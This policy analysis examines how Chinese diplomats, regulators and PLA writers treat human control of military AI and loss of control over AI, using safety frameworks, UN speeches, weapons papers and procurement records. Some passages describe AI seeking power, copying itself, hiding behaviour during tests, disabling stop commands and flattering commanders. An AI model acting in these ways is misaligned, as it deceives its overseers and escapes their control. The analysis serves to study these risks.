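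### The general AI texts

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), which Xi proposed in October 2023, is China's main statement on AI as a whole. It asks "all countries, especially major countries" to take a prudent and responsible attitude to military AI. Two paragraphs later, it asks "R&D entities", the organisations that develop AI, to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Read literally, the second request would cover a company that makes weapons software but not an army that only uses it.

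The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, later described runaway AI in more detail. It lists among the ethical risks AI that acquires outside resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and attempts "to seize control from humans". The emphasis on self-awareness is questionable, since a system without any awareness could still resist being switched off because that would prevent it from finishing its task.

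TC260 matched each risk with technical measures, but for this risk it offered only emergency controls on AI in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure. An AI system that copied itself out of a developer's laboratory might not be in any of those sectors. The framework discusses weapons mainly as things AI could help non-experts build, and does not discuss how armed forces use AI.

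Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). An appendix calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep "final decision-making authority". The new version also made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" (China Daily, 2025).

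Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes the passage in version 2.0 on AI escaping control. The passage describes "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" that could lead AI to compete with humanity for control. Developers would have to test their models regularly for signs of this. Version 2.0 also uses "loss of control" for a different problem, in which terrorists learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In that case, people have lost control of dangerous knowledge, though the AI may be doing what its users ask.

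The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published seven weeks before version 2.0, mentions neither military use nor loss of control. It is a plan for international cooperation, and its thirteen points are mostly about infrastructure, data, energy, open-source software and help for developing countries. It refers to "safety and controllability", and its point on safety covers risk assessment, testing and emergency response. The omission probably reflects the plan's purpose rather than a change of policy, since version 2.0 used stronger language so soon afterwards.

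China announced another AI cooperation plan on 17 July 2026, from the National Development and Reform Commission (its economic planning agency) and other departments. *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) lists measures including more high-quality data, better access to computing power and open-source development. These measures concern the supply of AI and are not evidence of a new position on control.

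| Text | Military use | Loss of control | Wording on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance Initiative, 2023 | Yes, in one sentence | Not by name | AI "always remains under human control" |
| Safety Framework 1.0, 2024 | No, only misuse by others to make weapons | Yes | AI "attempting to seize control from humans" |
| Safety Framework 2.0, 2025 | Its weapons passage concerns terrorists and extremists | Yes, as a principle | "AI is always under human control" |
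| Action Plan, 2025 | No | No | "safety and controllability" |

### Statements in the Security Council

Chinese diplomats at the UN Security Council come closest to treating military control and loss of control over AI as one problem. At the council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted to keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" (Zhang 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). He asked countries to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and, in the same sentence, that "autonomous machine killing does not occur". He also said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zhang then turned to the duties of leading technology companies, so his concern extended beyond military AI. He discussed military AI at more length under a separate heading on peaceful use.

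His successor, Fu Cong, was briefer. In October 2024 he told the council that people must keep AI under their control "at all times" and prevent machines from killing autonomously (Fu, 2024, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). Two months later he separated the two subjects more clearly. According to the UN Security Council's official record, he called for AI in general to be safe, reliable, fair and "under control", and also for military technologies to be under human control.

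In the same record, the translator describes Fu's account of the Lima statement as a decision that "nuclear weapons must be under the control of humans". Fu spoke in Chinese, and the translator seems to have chosen the wider of the two readings the Chinese sentence allows.

In September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu again linked human control over AI in general with human control over weapons. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, he wanted to ensure that AI remains under human control and to prevent "the emergence of lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention".

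| Date | Speaker | AI in general | Weapons | Joined in one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang | No "risks beyond human control" | No "autonomous machine killing" | Yes |
| October 2024 | Fu | Under human control "at all times" | Prevent machines' "autonomous killing" | Yes |
| December 2024 | Fu | "Under control" | Military technologies "under human control" | No |
| September 2025 | Ma | "Under human control" | Prevent autonomous weapons without human intervention | Yes |

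Zhang, Fu and Ma put the two aims in one sentence without explaining how they are related. They might have seen autonomous killing as an example of AI escaping control, or simply as another safety risk. The South Korean ambassador drew a clearer distinction in December 2024, when he said that threats could come from people abusing AI but also from "AI being out of human control".

The speeches also sound stricter about weapons than China's proposals in Geneva. Ma wanted to prevent lethal autonomous weapons from emerging, which seems to rule out building them as well as using them. He also mentioned only one of China's five conditions for a ban, the absence of human intervention. Perhaps he was using China's narrow 2018 definition of "lethal autonomous weapons", which already included the other four. But a listener who hadn't read the Geneva papers would have understood that China opposes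 any weapon that kills without human intervention.

A speech is unlikely to introduce a new definition, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did not draw attention to this sentence. The ministry's summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), replaces it with a general call for "peaceful utilization and security and controllability".

China nevertheless accepts that AI as a whole could escape control. The US government was then unwilling to discuss the risk in these terms. At the same meeting, the American delegate listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that he thought were obstructing the use of AI.

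### Lost control in the weapons papers

China's military papers do not use the phrase "loss of control", but two of the five characteristics in its 2022 working paper describe it. The paper would prohibit a weapon only if, among other things, there is "no way to terminate the operation" and the weapon can learn by itself "in a degree exceeding human expectations". People would no longer know what a weapon that had learned this way could do.

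The concern about weapons that learn resembles the later concern about AI in general. Framework 2.0 describes the sudden leap in AI's intelligence as 超预期, "exceeding expectations". In both documents, developers lose control of a system because its abilities have grown beyond what they planned for. The main difference is that the weapon learns by interacting with its surroundings, presumably in the field, whereas a general model might gain an unexpected ability during training.

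The weapons papers leave out several other ways to lose control:

- **Deception.** A system might behave well whenever it detects a test and differently afterwards. China asks for "reliable" weapons, but does not consider that a reliability test could itself be misleading.
- **Resistance to shutdown.** China's condition depends on whether people have a way to stop the weapon. It does not mention software that disables a stop command which used to work. The requirement that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon "at any time" would still exclude such a weapon, but the cause matters to the engineer. A stronger radio signal overcomes jamming, whereas resistance calls for a switch that the software cannot reach.
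- **General-purpose models.** The 2021 and 2022 papers require control over weapon systems. A language model that plans an air campaign is not a weapon, even if commanders follow most of its advice. The same model might also run supply lines and sort intelligence, so one fault could affect all three at once.
- **Errors that spread between opposing systems.** China asks governments to avoid miscalculation and wants military AI to help in "preventing escalation of unintended conflicts". It does not discuss how two automated systems might cause such a conflict together.

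The last of these can happen even when each side controls its own weapons. Suppose two countries send uncrewed boats to patrol the same strait. One boat turns towards the other to identify it. The other boat's software classifies the turn as an attack and starts jamming. The first boat's software treats jamming as the start of an attack and fires. All this takes eight seconds. Both operators have a working stop command, and both boats follow their rules.

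Under the 2022 paper, both boats could be acceptable weapons because each operator could suspend its boat at any time. Inspecting either boat alone would not have revealed the fault. The two governments would have had to compare their rules beforehand or agree that neither boat would fire without an officer's approval.

These gaps exist partly because China wrote the papers in 2021 and 2022, before general-purpose models became a major subject of diplomacy. But the passages on human control in its military texts of 2025 and 2026 still concentrate on weapon systems. Fu's statement of December 2024 was a little broader, since he wanted control over the "relevant technologies".

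### Approval without judgment

The most practical Chinese advice on careless approval is in the 2024 civilian framework. TC260 told users in key sectors to supervise AI, keep it under human authorisation and control, and avoid "complete reliance on AI for decision making". It also told them to record each time people reject an AI decision, study the disagreements, and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

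Recording rejections is useful, but a low count is ambiguous. If a hospital's staff reject five of 1,000 recommendations in a month, the system may be excellent or the staff may have stopped checking. A supervisor could find out which by adding 50 recommendations known to be wrong. If the staff reject 45 of them, their approval is some evidence that a recommendation is sound, but if they reject only three, it is almost no evidence. TC260 did not ask for such a test, but an army could run one on a targeting office during an exercise.

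In a 2021 paper on military AI, the Chinese government asked for "necessary training for operators" and made people ultimately responsible, but neither measure ensures that an operator has the time or information to disagree with the system. Framework 2.0's call for people to keep final authority doesn't ensure this either, since an officer could have final authority and still spend only twenty seconds on each target.

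Chinese officials have criticised the military use of AI abroad. Fu told the Security Council in October 2024 that "AI-driven algorithms and remote manipulation" had caused civilian casualties in Gaza and Lebanon. In March 2026 the Defence Ministry objected to letting AI "excessively affect war decisions", which is the clearest official Chinese reference to the danger of losing control over AI in war. Neither statement included a proposed safeguard.

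| Text | Weapon escapes its operator | Approval without judgment | General AI acts against its developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI paper, 2021 | Yes, human control and efforts to allow suspension | Partly, through training and responsibility | No |
| Autonomous weapons paper, 2022 | Yes, in most detail | Partly, through training | No |
| Governance Initiative, 2023 | No | No | In general terms, through human control |
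| Safety Framework 1.0, 2024 | No | Yes, for users in key sectors | Yes, but with few remedies |
| Safety Framework 2.0, 2025 | Has circuit breakers, but for AI in general | Partly, through final human authority | Yes, in most detail |
| Action Plan, 2025 | No | No | No |
| Security Council statements, 2023–2025 | Yes, as "autonomous killing" | Only as criticism of recent wars | In general terms |
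| Defence Ministry, March 2026 | Yes, control over weapon systems in the English text | Yes, as criticism of the United States | No |

### Who writes which rules

Different officials write these texts. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles diplomacy on military AI. Its deputy head, Li Chijiang, led the delegation to the 2026 summit in A Coruña and presented what China calls "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs. These diplomats are not trying to keep AI out of armed forces. In June 2026 Ambassador Shen Jian called its military use an "irreversible trend", Fudan University reported.

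The main civilian regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet, data and AI. Sheehan and Singer report that the CAC guided the work on Framework 2.0 and that two bodies under it, TC260 and the national computer emergency centre, released the framework. Research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed. The framework is not binding, but Chinese agencies have already turned parts of version 1.0 into technical standards, for instance on labelling AI-generated content.

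The CAC published version 2.0 of the framework in Chinese and English and presented it as a basis for international cooperation, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer still think it is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week. If they are right, the framework is better evidence than a UN speech of what Chinese experts worry about, but weaker evidence of what China would accept in a treaty.

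Neither group commands the PLA. Chinese law also sometimes treats military and civilian technology separately. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, leaves military networks to rules set by the Central Military Commission, and the Data Security Law of 2021 does the same for military data. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so a model that the PLA used only internally would fall outside them.

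The safety framework is less clear about whether it covers military AI. The European Union's AI Act explicitly excludes systems used only for military purposes, but version 1.0 of the Chinese framework has no such exclusion. Nothing in it is addressed to the armed forces either. It lists "government departments" among users in key sectors, but that term does not naturally cover an army that answers to the Party. TC260 wrote version 1.0 to carry out Xi's 2023 initiative but left out the initiative's sentence on military AI. The most likely explanation is that TC260 thought military use was another body's responsibility.

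The same AI model can serve both civilian and military users. If a Chinese company sells one model to hospitals and to the PLA, civilian officials can press for circuit breakers in the hospital version, but the PLA and its supplier decide whether the military version needs them. The Foreign Ministry speaks about both civilian and military AI, which helps explain why China's positions on the two sound more unified at the UN than in the technical documents. However, the ministry has no authority over how the PLA configures a model.

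### One principle or a shared phrase

China may apply a single principle, that people must stay in control of AI, to both weapons and general systems. Or "human control" may be a stock phrase that arms control diplomats and AI regulators understand differently.

The wording of Chinese statements gives some support to the idea that a single principle of human control covers both civilian and military AI. In September 2021 a committee under China's science ministry issued a code of ethics for AI that gave people the right to suspend an AI system at any time and called for AI to remain under human control. China's military AI paper, published three months later, contained both ideas. Under Framework 2.0, AI should be 始终处于人类控制之下, "always under human control". In September 2026 the Defence Ministry's spokesman used the same phrase, minus one character, for weapon systems. The title of the ministry's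 March 2026 answer on military AI also included 失控, "loss of control", the word that civilian experts use for runaway systems.

The two fields also share some methods. The 2021 military paper and the 2023 initiative both call for regulation by tier and category, and China has proposed risk-based testing for both military and civilian AI.

Li Qiang, who wrote the entry on loss of control in the Tsinghua CISS glossary, comes closest to treating military control and loss of control over AI as one problem. He directs a military law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. He found no established Chinese definition of loss of control over AI, so he proposed that it occurs when a system fails to operate as people intended or when people cannot exercise "effective oversight and intervention". A jammed drone meets the second condition, and a general model that acts against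 its developers could meet both. Careless human approval might also count as loss of control if oversight has to be effective.

Li also borrows two tests that international courts have used to decide whether a state controlled an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it pays or equips the group and also helps to plan and coordinate its operations. "Effective control" is stricter and, in Li's account, requires proof that the state directly ordered the acts. He suggests applying these tests to an AI system instead of an armed group. A commander who equips a drone swarm and plans its mission would then have overall control, but might not have effective control of a strike that the swarm itself chose.

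The comparison is helpful for assigning responsibility but less helpful for preventing harm, because a state can be responsible for an armed group it cannot stop. In his entry, Li also applies his definition to AI agents and to knowledge of weapons of mass destruction, but he does not discuss autonomous weapons.

Other analysts describe the civilian concern with little reference to battlefield weapons. Sheehan and Singer treat loss of control as one of nearly thirty risks in a plan for domestic standards. They cite Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who welcomed the attention to existential risks and gave as examples the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI whose behaviour evolves out of control. According to China Daily, Wang thinks the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. None of them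 set out to compare the civilian and military texts, but their accounts fit the view that "loss of control" means different things in the two.

China's concrete measures for civilian and military AI have also moved in opposite directions, which suggests that it is not applying one principle to both. If it were, a safeguard adopted in one field should eventually appear in the other. In September 2025, civilian experts became more specific about stopping AI, proposing circuit breakers and one-click control. China's main military texts, however, have not mentioned the ability to suspend a weapon since 2022.

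The stated purposes also differ. China's 2025 arms control white paper presents human control as a way to "prevent unauthorized actions" by weapons, while Framework 2.0 addresses risks to the survival of humanity.

On balance, China's proposals make more sense if human control of military AI and loss of control over AI are separate ideas, although a single principle better explains its speeches. The shared wording is limited evidence of a single principle because Chinese officials repeat approved phrases across many subjects, and 失控 ("loss of control") is an everyday word that also describes a skidding car.

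Military control and loss of control over AI may still share a political concern. Sheehan and Singer observe that AI which escapes human control also escapes the Party's control. A drone that ignored its orders would also escape the Party's control. This is an inference about motive, but it would help explain why Chinese military texts contain so little about careless approval, since an officer who accepts every target a machine proposes may be exercising no judgment but is still obeying the chain of command.

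## What the Chinese military says and builds

Writers in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, worry about officers trusting software too much, a danger that China's diplomatic papers barely address. They also want AI in almost every part of the force. Procurement records show the PLA seeking AI on a large scale, but they contain more information about software that finds targets than about weapons that attack on their own.

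### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA calls the kind of war it expects "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争). In the official account, the PLA's modernization has three stages. Mechanization brought in modern machinery, informatization linked it with networks and data, and intelligentization adds AI.

Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, cites three authoritative texts on military AI. The government's AI development plan of July 2017 called for AI in command decisions, war games and defence equipment. That autumn Xi urged a Party congress to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". The defence white paper of July 2019 described intelligentized war as "on the horizon". None of the passages she quotes sets a limit on what machines may decide, and by 2020 the Central Military Commission had not published a strategy that might have set one.

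The PLA expects AI to help mainly by finding the right targets quickly, as Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul explain in *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), a study from Georgetown University's research centre CSET. The PLA's doctrine of "system destruction warfare" aims to paralyse an enemy by striking command posts, sensors and communications. A related concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", relies on AI to identify the enemy's weak points.

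Much of this is still an aim. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, describes a continuing debate among Chinese writers about what AI would change. The Pentagon's 2025 annual report on China concluded that the PLA was still developing the concepts and the capabilities, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*.

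The PLA's official dictionary defined an AI weapon in 2011, seven years before China's diplomats listed their five characteristics. It describes a weapon that uses AI to "pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically", in Kania's translation. Apart from requiring AI, this is close to the American and Red Cross descriptions of an autonomous weapon, and it has none of the extra conditions that make the diplomats' definition so narrow. Kania cautioned in 2018 that Chinese military thinking had changed since 2011.

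### What PLA writers leave to people

PLA Daily's theory articles are non-binding arguments by individual officers and scholars, but they show which views the army is willing to print. A keyword study in War on the Rocks describes a consistent message in Chinese military journalism, in which AI processes information and proposes options while the commander decides. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) quotes a PLA Daily article from New Year's Eve 2024 that called for AI to remain "a tool guided by human judgment". On 3 December 2026, PLA Daily published *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026) ("How command skills can meet the challenge of algorithms"), which leaves value judgments and "ultimate responsibility" (终极责任) to people.

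According to CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a 2021 article in PLA Daily predicted that machines would take the lead in carrying out operations, while people would plan, make the final decisions and keep top-level control. The article also predicted that AI would shorten the cycle of observing, deciding and acting to seconds. A commander could hardly approve each attack at that speed, so the final decisions would probably concern the operation as a whole.

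Five days after Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, PLA Daily published a fuller account of this division of labour. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026), in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding the change in ways of thinking in intelligentized warfare"), sum it up as 人脑定性、机器定量, roughly "people judge quality, machines measure quantity". Software sorts the data and estimates each plan's chance of success and its costs. The commander then chooses a plan that is good enough, because the best plan may change before anyone finds it.

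Two passages in the article are harder to reconcile with China's diplomacy. Zhang and Meng treat soldiers, drones and command centres as "nodes" that observe and judge threats without waiting for instructions. If an enemy destroys a command post, the remaining nodes continue the basic cycle of observation and judgment. Zhang and Meng do not write that a drone may then open fire. But CNA reports that another Chinese military article from 2021, on drones at sea, called for drones to "act independently" if they lost contact with other forces. To meet the 2022 working paper's condition that a weapon can be suspended at any time, a drone that has lost contact would have to stop attacking, for instance by flying home.

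In the second passage, Zhang and Meng want command systems to adjust their models during a war and correct the basis of their own judgments when new facts contradict them. These officers find learning in the field useful, although China's diplomats present it as a danger and list it among the five characteristics of the weapons China would ban. The article does not formally conflict with the proposed ban, because it concerns command software and a weapon would need all five characteristics to be banned.

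### Worries about speed and bad advice

PLA writers recognize that AI has limits. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) ("A look at uncertainty in intelligentized command"), a PLA Daily article from November, argues that AI has hidden uncertainty inside every link of the command chain rather than removing it, so officers are less likely to notice it.

Another article in the newspaper warned that sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users even when the users are plainly wrong, poses a "severe threat" to the quality of command decisions, according to the South China Morning Post. Suppose a general who already favours a landing at dawn asks a model to assess the plan, and the model finds reasons to support it. The software would be under human control in every sense that China's diplomats use, because the general directed it throughout and could switch it off, but he would not have the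 independent check he thought he was getting.

Despite these worries, PLA Daily still presents military AI as valuable. In April 2026, a month after the Defence Ministry criticised excessive American reliance on AI in war, a PLA Daily commentary treated the American use of AI against Iran as proof of the technology's "significant strategic value" and called its rapid adoption for combat "inevitable", the South China Morning Post reported.

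Kania argues that Chinese leaders are reluctant to delegate to individual officers, let alone machines, because they insist on the Communist Party's "absolute command" of the armed forces. In November 2026 China's Ministry of National Defense again promised to strengthen Party leadership throughout the military. Political reliability is also hard to guarantee in software. Kania recalls that operators took a Chinese chatbot offline after it answered "No" to the question "Do you love the Communist Party?"

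The Party's command of the military can conflict with human control. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA values AI decision aids partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgment. Leaders with that worry might prefer predictable software to an officer who improvises, but they would also be relying on the officers they trust least to catch the software's mistakes.

### Autonomy shown and autonomy advertised

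A drone may be called "autonomous" because it can land by itself, recognise a tank, or choose a tank and attack it without further input. Only the last ability makes it an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. That ability is also the hardest to observe because, as Kania points out, nobody can tell from a drone's appearance whether a person is controlling it by radio.

The Attack-21, or GJ-21, is a stealth drone with an internal weapons bay. China first showed it at a parade in 2025, according to MarineLink's *Chinese Stealth Drone Successfully Takes Off, Lands on Amphibious Assault Ship* (2026). On 30 October 2026, Xinhua's *China's first shipborne stealth reconnaissance-strike integrated drone completes first takeoff, landing* (2026) announced that the drone had taken off from and landed on the *Sichuan*, an amphibious assault ship with an electromagnetic catapult and an automated landing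 guidance system. On 6 November, China's Ministry of National Defense called this an important result but did not mention autonomy.

Even the claim that the GJ-21 drone landed automatically is partly an inference. In Global Times' *Experts highlight role of automated assistance system in GJ-21 stealth drone's takeoff* (2026), the commentator Wei Dongxu thought it "highly likely" that the drone and the ship would rely on automated assistance. A second expert, Wang Yunfei, mentioned remote control as well as onboard AI. An experimental American drone, the X-47B, landed itself on an aircraft carrier in 2013. The Chinese landing is good evidence of skill in flight control, but it doesn't show how the GJ-21 would select a target.

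The clearest example of an autonomous weapon that China is known to have acquired is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that seeks out and attacks radars. China bought it in the 1990s, and a Chinese manufacturer later exhibited a similar weapon, the ASN-301. China's proposed ban would not cover munitions like these.

| System | Public evidence | Moves or lands by itself | Chooses its own targets |
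|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy loitering munition | Israeli design, bought in the 1990s | Yes, by design | Yes, among radars |
| GJ-1 armed drone | Its designer's description | Advertised, for landing in unexpected conditions | Not shown |
| JARI uncrewed warship | Defence exhibition, September 2018 | Advertised | Not shown |
| Export drones that worried the Pentagon | Sellers' claims, 2019 | Advertised | Advertised |
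| Jets that accompany piloted aircraft | Parade in Beijing, September 2025 | Advertised | Not shown |
| GJ-21 stealth drone | Landing on the *Sichuan*, 2026 | Very likely | Not shown |

The boldest claims of autonomy are made in selling export drones. In November 2019 Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, said Chinese firms were selling drones to the Middle East as "capable of full autonomy", including targeted strikes. Kania thinks he may have meant a drone made by the company Ziyan. Sales claims may be exaggerated, and the PLA does not necessarily use the models that are exported. Parades are also weak evidence of autonomy. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) describes the jets in the 2025 parade as autonomous, but spectators could not see what such a jet would do after losing its radio link.

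A missile designer at the state company CASIC, quoted by Kania, expected future cruise missiles to have "a very high level of AI and autonomy". Commanders would be able to control them in real time, give them new tasks in flight, or fire and forget them. Because commanders could choose a different degree of control for each launch, it would be difficult to classify the missile in advance.

Evidence on swarms is mostly about coordination. PLA writers have discussed since at least 2020 how one command node could direct dozens of drones, according to *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a report by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. An operator may still pick every target for drones that hold formation and avoid collisions. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* gives the most worrying account. It summarizes a magazine article about PLA-linked research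 on lethal swarms for urban warfare, possibly in Taiwan, which aims at strikes with "minimal human oversight". The summary is evidence of interest in such weapons but does not establish that the PLA has any.

### What the PLA asks companies to build

Procurement notices are better evidence than parades because the PLA writes them to get something it wants. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments.

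American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a time, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned the last. The requests included software to recognise camouflaged people, combine satellite and video images, and identify submarines by sound. Some were closer to the attack, such as requests for tools to help missiles separate targets from background clutter and help torpedoes home in on their targets.

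One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. If each aircraft needed one decision every ten minutes, a single operator would have to make one every seven and a half seconds. The PLA would therefore need several operators or would have to leave many decisions to software. Another notice asked for a command system for groups of uncrewed vehicles that uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. China's papers on weapons do not discuss general-purpose models of this kind.

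Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons, had no access to classified documents, and mostly left notices about robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies. The small number of requests for software that decides to attack is therefore only weak evidence that the PLA does not want it.

A request also does not prove that anyone delivered a working product. Contract awards are a step closer to delivery. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years, with 1,560 organisations as winners. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records and found efforts to develop autonomous target recognition, but could not establish whether companies had built all the products.

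There are some signs that the PLA is using AI. In July 2026 PLA Daily published *"数智参谋"的算法升级了* (2026) ("The 'digital staff officer' gets an algorithm upgrade"), a feature about engineers improving one unit's planning software. The Pentagon's report for 2025 lists decision-making assistance and uncrewed systems among China's military AI investments in 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2025). On this evidence, AI that advises officers is probably closer to routine use in the PLA than new weapons that choose their own targets.

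### Rules for China's own forces

In 2020 Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The PLA had also published nothing about how it tests such weapons. China's later statements on human control, in the 2025 arms control white paper and the Defence Ministry's answers in 2026, set out a principle but do not specify which official must approve a weapon or what test it must pass.

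The PLA may have internal rules, since it keeps much of its regulation secret. An unpublished order can bind a Chinese officer as firmly as a published one, but foreign governments cannot use a secret rule to predict what Chinese forces will do, and they cannot complain when an officer breaks it.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which China joined in 1983, requires it to review new weapons. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances.

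Article 36 does not require a state to publish its reviews or follow a particular procedure. It does not mention human control either, so a reviewer could approve a weapon that nobody can recall, as long as its use would otherwise be lawful. It is debatable whether the article covers software that only recommends targets. The PLA's short deadlines leave little time to review prototypes. A system that adjusts its own models in wartime, as Zhang and Meng want, might need another review after each important change.

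Kania found that in 2020 the PLA had no legal career path directly comparable to the American military's corps of lawyers, although some Chinese officers wanted legal experts in the chain of command. The PLA's Academy of Military Science held a conference on the legal problems of military AI in September 2019. China is secretive about its own reviews, so other countries could make the same complaint about them that China made about national reviews in 2016.

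### Why the words and the programmes differ

China's known weapons do not strictly contradict its diplomacy. China offered to ban only the use of weapons with five characteristics, and none of the systems described here is known to have all five. Critics doubt that any army would want such weapons. However, the Chinese military is pursuing autonomy without a published rule, even though the Defence Ministry repeated in September 2026 the promise that weapons will always be under human control.

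Kania suggested in 2018 that China might be deliberately ambiguous so that it could side with the governments that wanted a ban and still develop almost anything. Her suggestion largely fits China's behavior. China has never explained which weapon systems are "relevant", and the PLA kept asking for target-recognition software after the 2022 working paper, which suggests that China's diplomacy has little effect on what the PLA seeks. The working paper fits her suggestion less well, because a government that wanted only freedom of action had no need to add the condition about suspension, which a weapon like the Harpy would fail.

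China may instead have wanted to restrain the United States. Kania raised this possibility too, because public opinion puts more pressure on democratic governments. She connected it with "legal warfare", the PLA's idea of using law to constrain and discredit an opponent. If this was China's aim, one would expect frequent criticism of American military AI, which the Defence Ministry has supplied, and proposals for rules that would hurt American programmes. But China's narrow ban would stop no known American weapon, and there is no report that China pressed Washington to give way when it was openly resisting negotiations in Geneva in 2026. The evidence fits a wish to embarrass the United States better than a serious attempt to restrain it.

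A sincere fear of unreliable weapons would explain the articles about sycophancy and hidden uncertainty. PLA Daily's readers are mainly Chinese soldiers, so the articles are unlikely to be meant to impress foreign diplomats. In 2018 Kania also expected the PLA to insist on being able to control its weapons, whatever China's motives in Geneva. But the articles express more fear of bad decisions and lost battles than of civilian deaths. That fear would lead the PLA to want better radio links, testing and training, none of which requires a treaty. It does not explain China's narrow definition of the weapons to be banned, since an army can have good reason to fear a weapon with only two or three of the five characteristics.

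Hedging is the least dramatic explanation. China has joined every discussion, accepted general principles and put off binding limits. A government that does not know how useful autonomous weapons will be, or what its rivals will build, has reason to do all three. The PLA's many small, short contracts also suggest that it is still finding out what works. In 2020 Kania found no clear evidence that the PLA was more inclined than other armed forces to remove people from decisions, and observed that none of the major militaries would accept serious constraints. Hedging alone does not explain why China announced support for a ban in 2018, when the United States and Russia rejected one. China must also have seen some value in appearing to favour restraint.

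These motives can coexist, particularly because the diplomats who write the papers do not run the weapons programmes. Hedging explains the most with the fewest assumptions, and fear of unreliable systems explains why PLA writers keep insisting on the commander's role. Deliberate ambiguity is hard to distinguish from hedging because both lead a government to avoid commitments, but a public Chinese counterpart to Directive 3000.09 would help. A government that was only hedging could publish such a rule with little risk, since it could amend it later, whereas one that depended on ambiguity would avoid doing so because the rule would have to define "control". China's failure to publish one supports Kania's argument only slightly, because the PLA is secretive about most of its rules.
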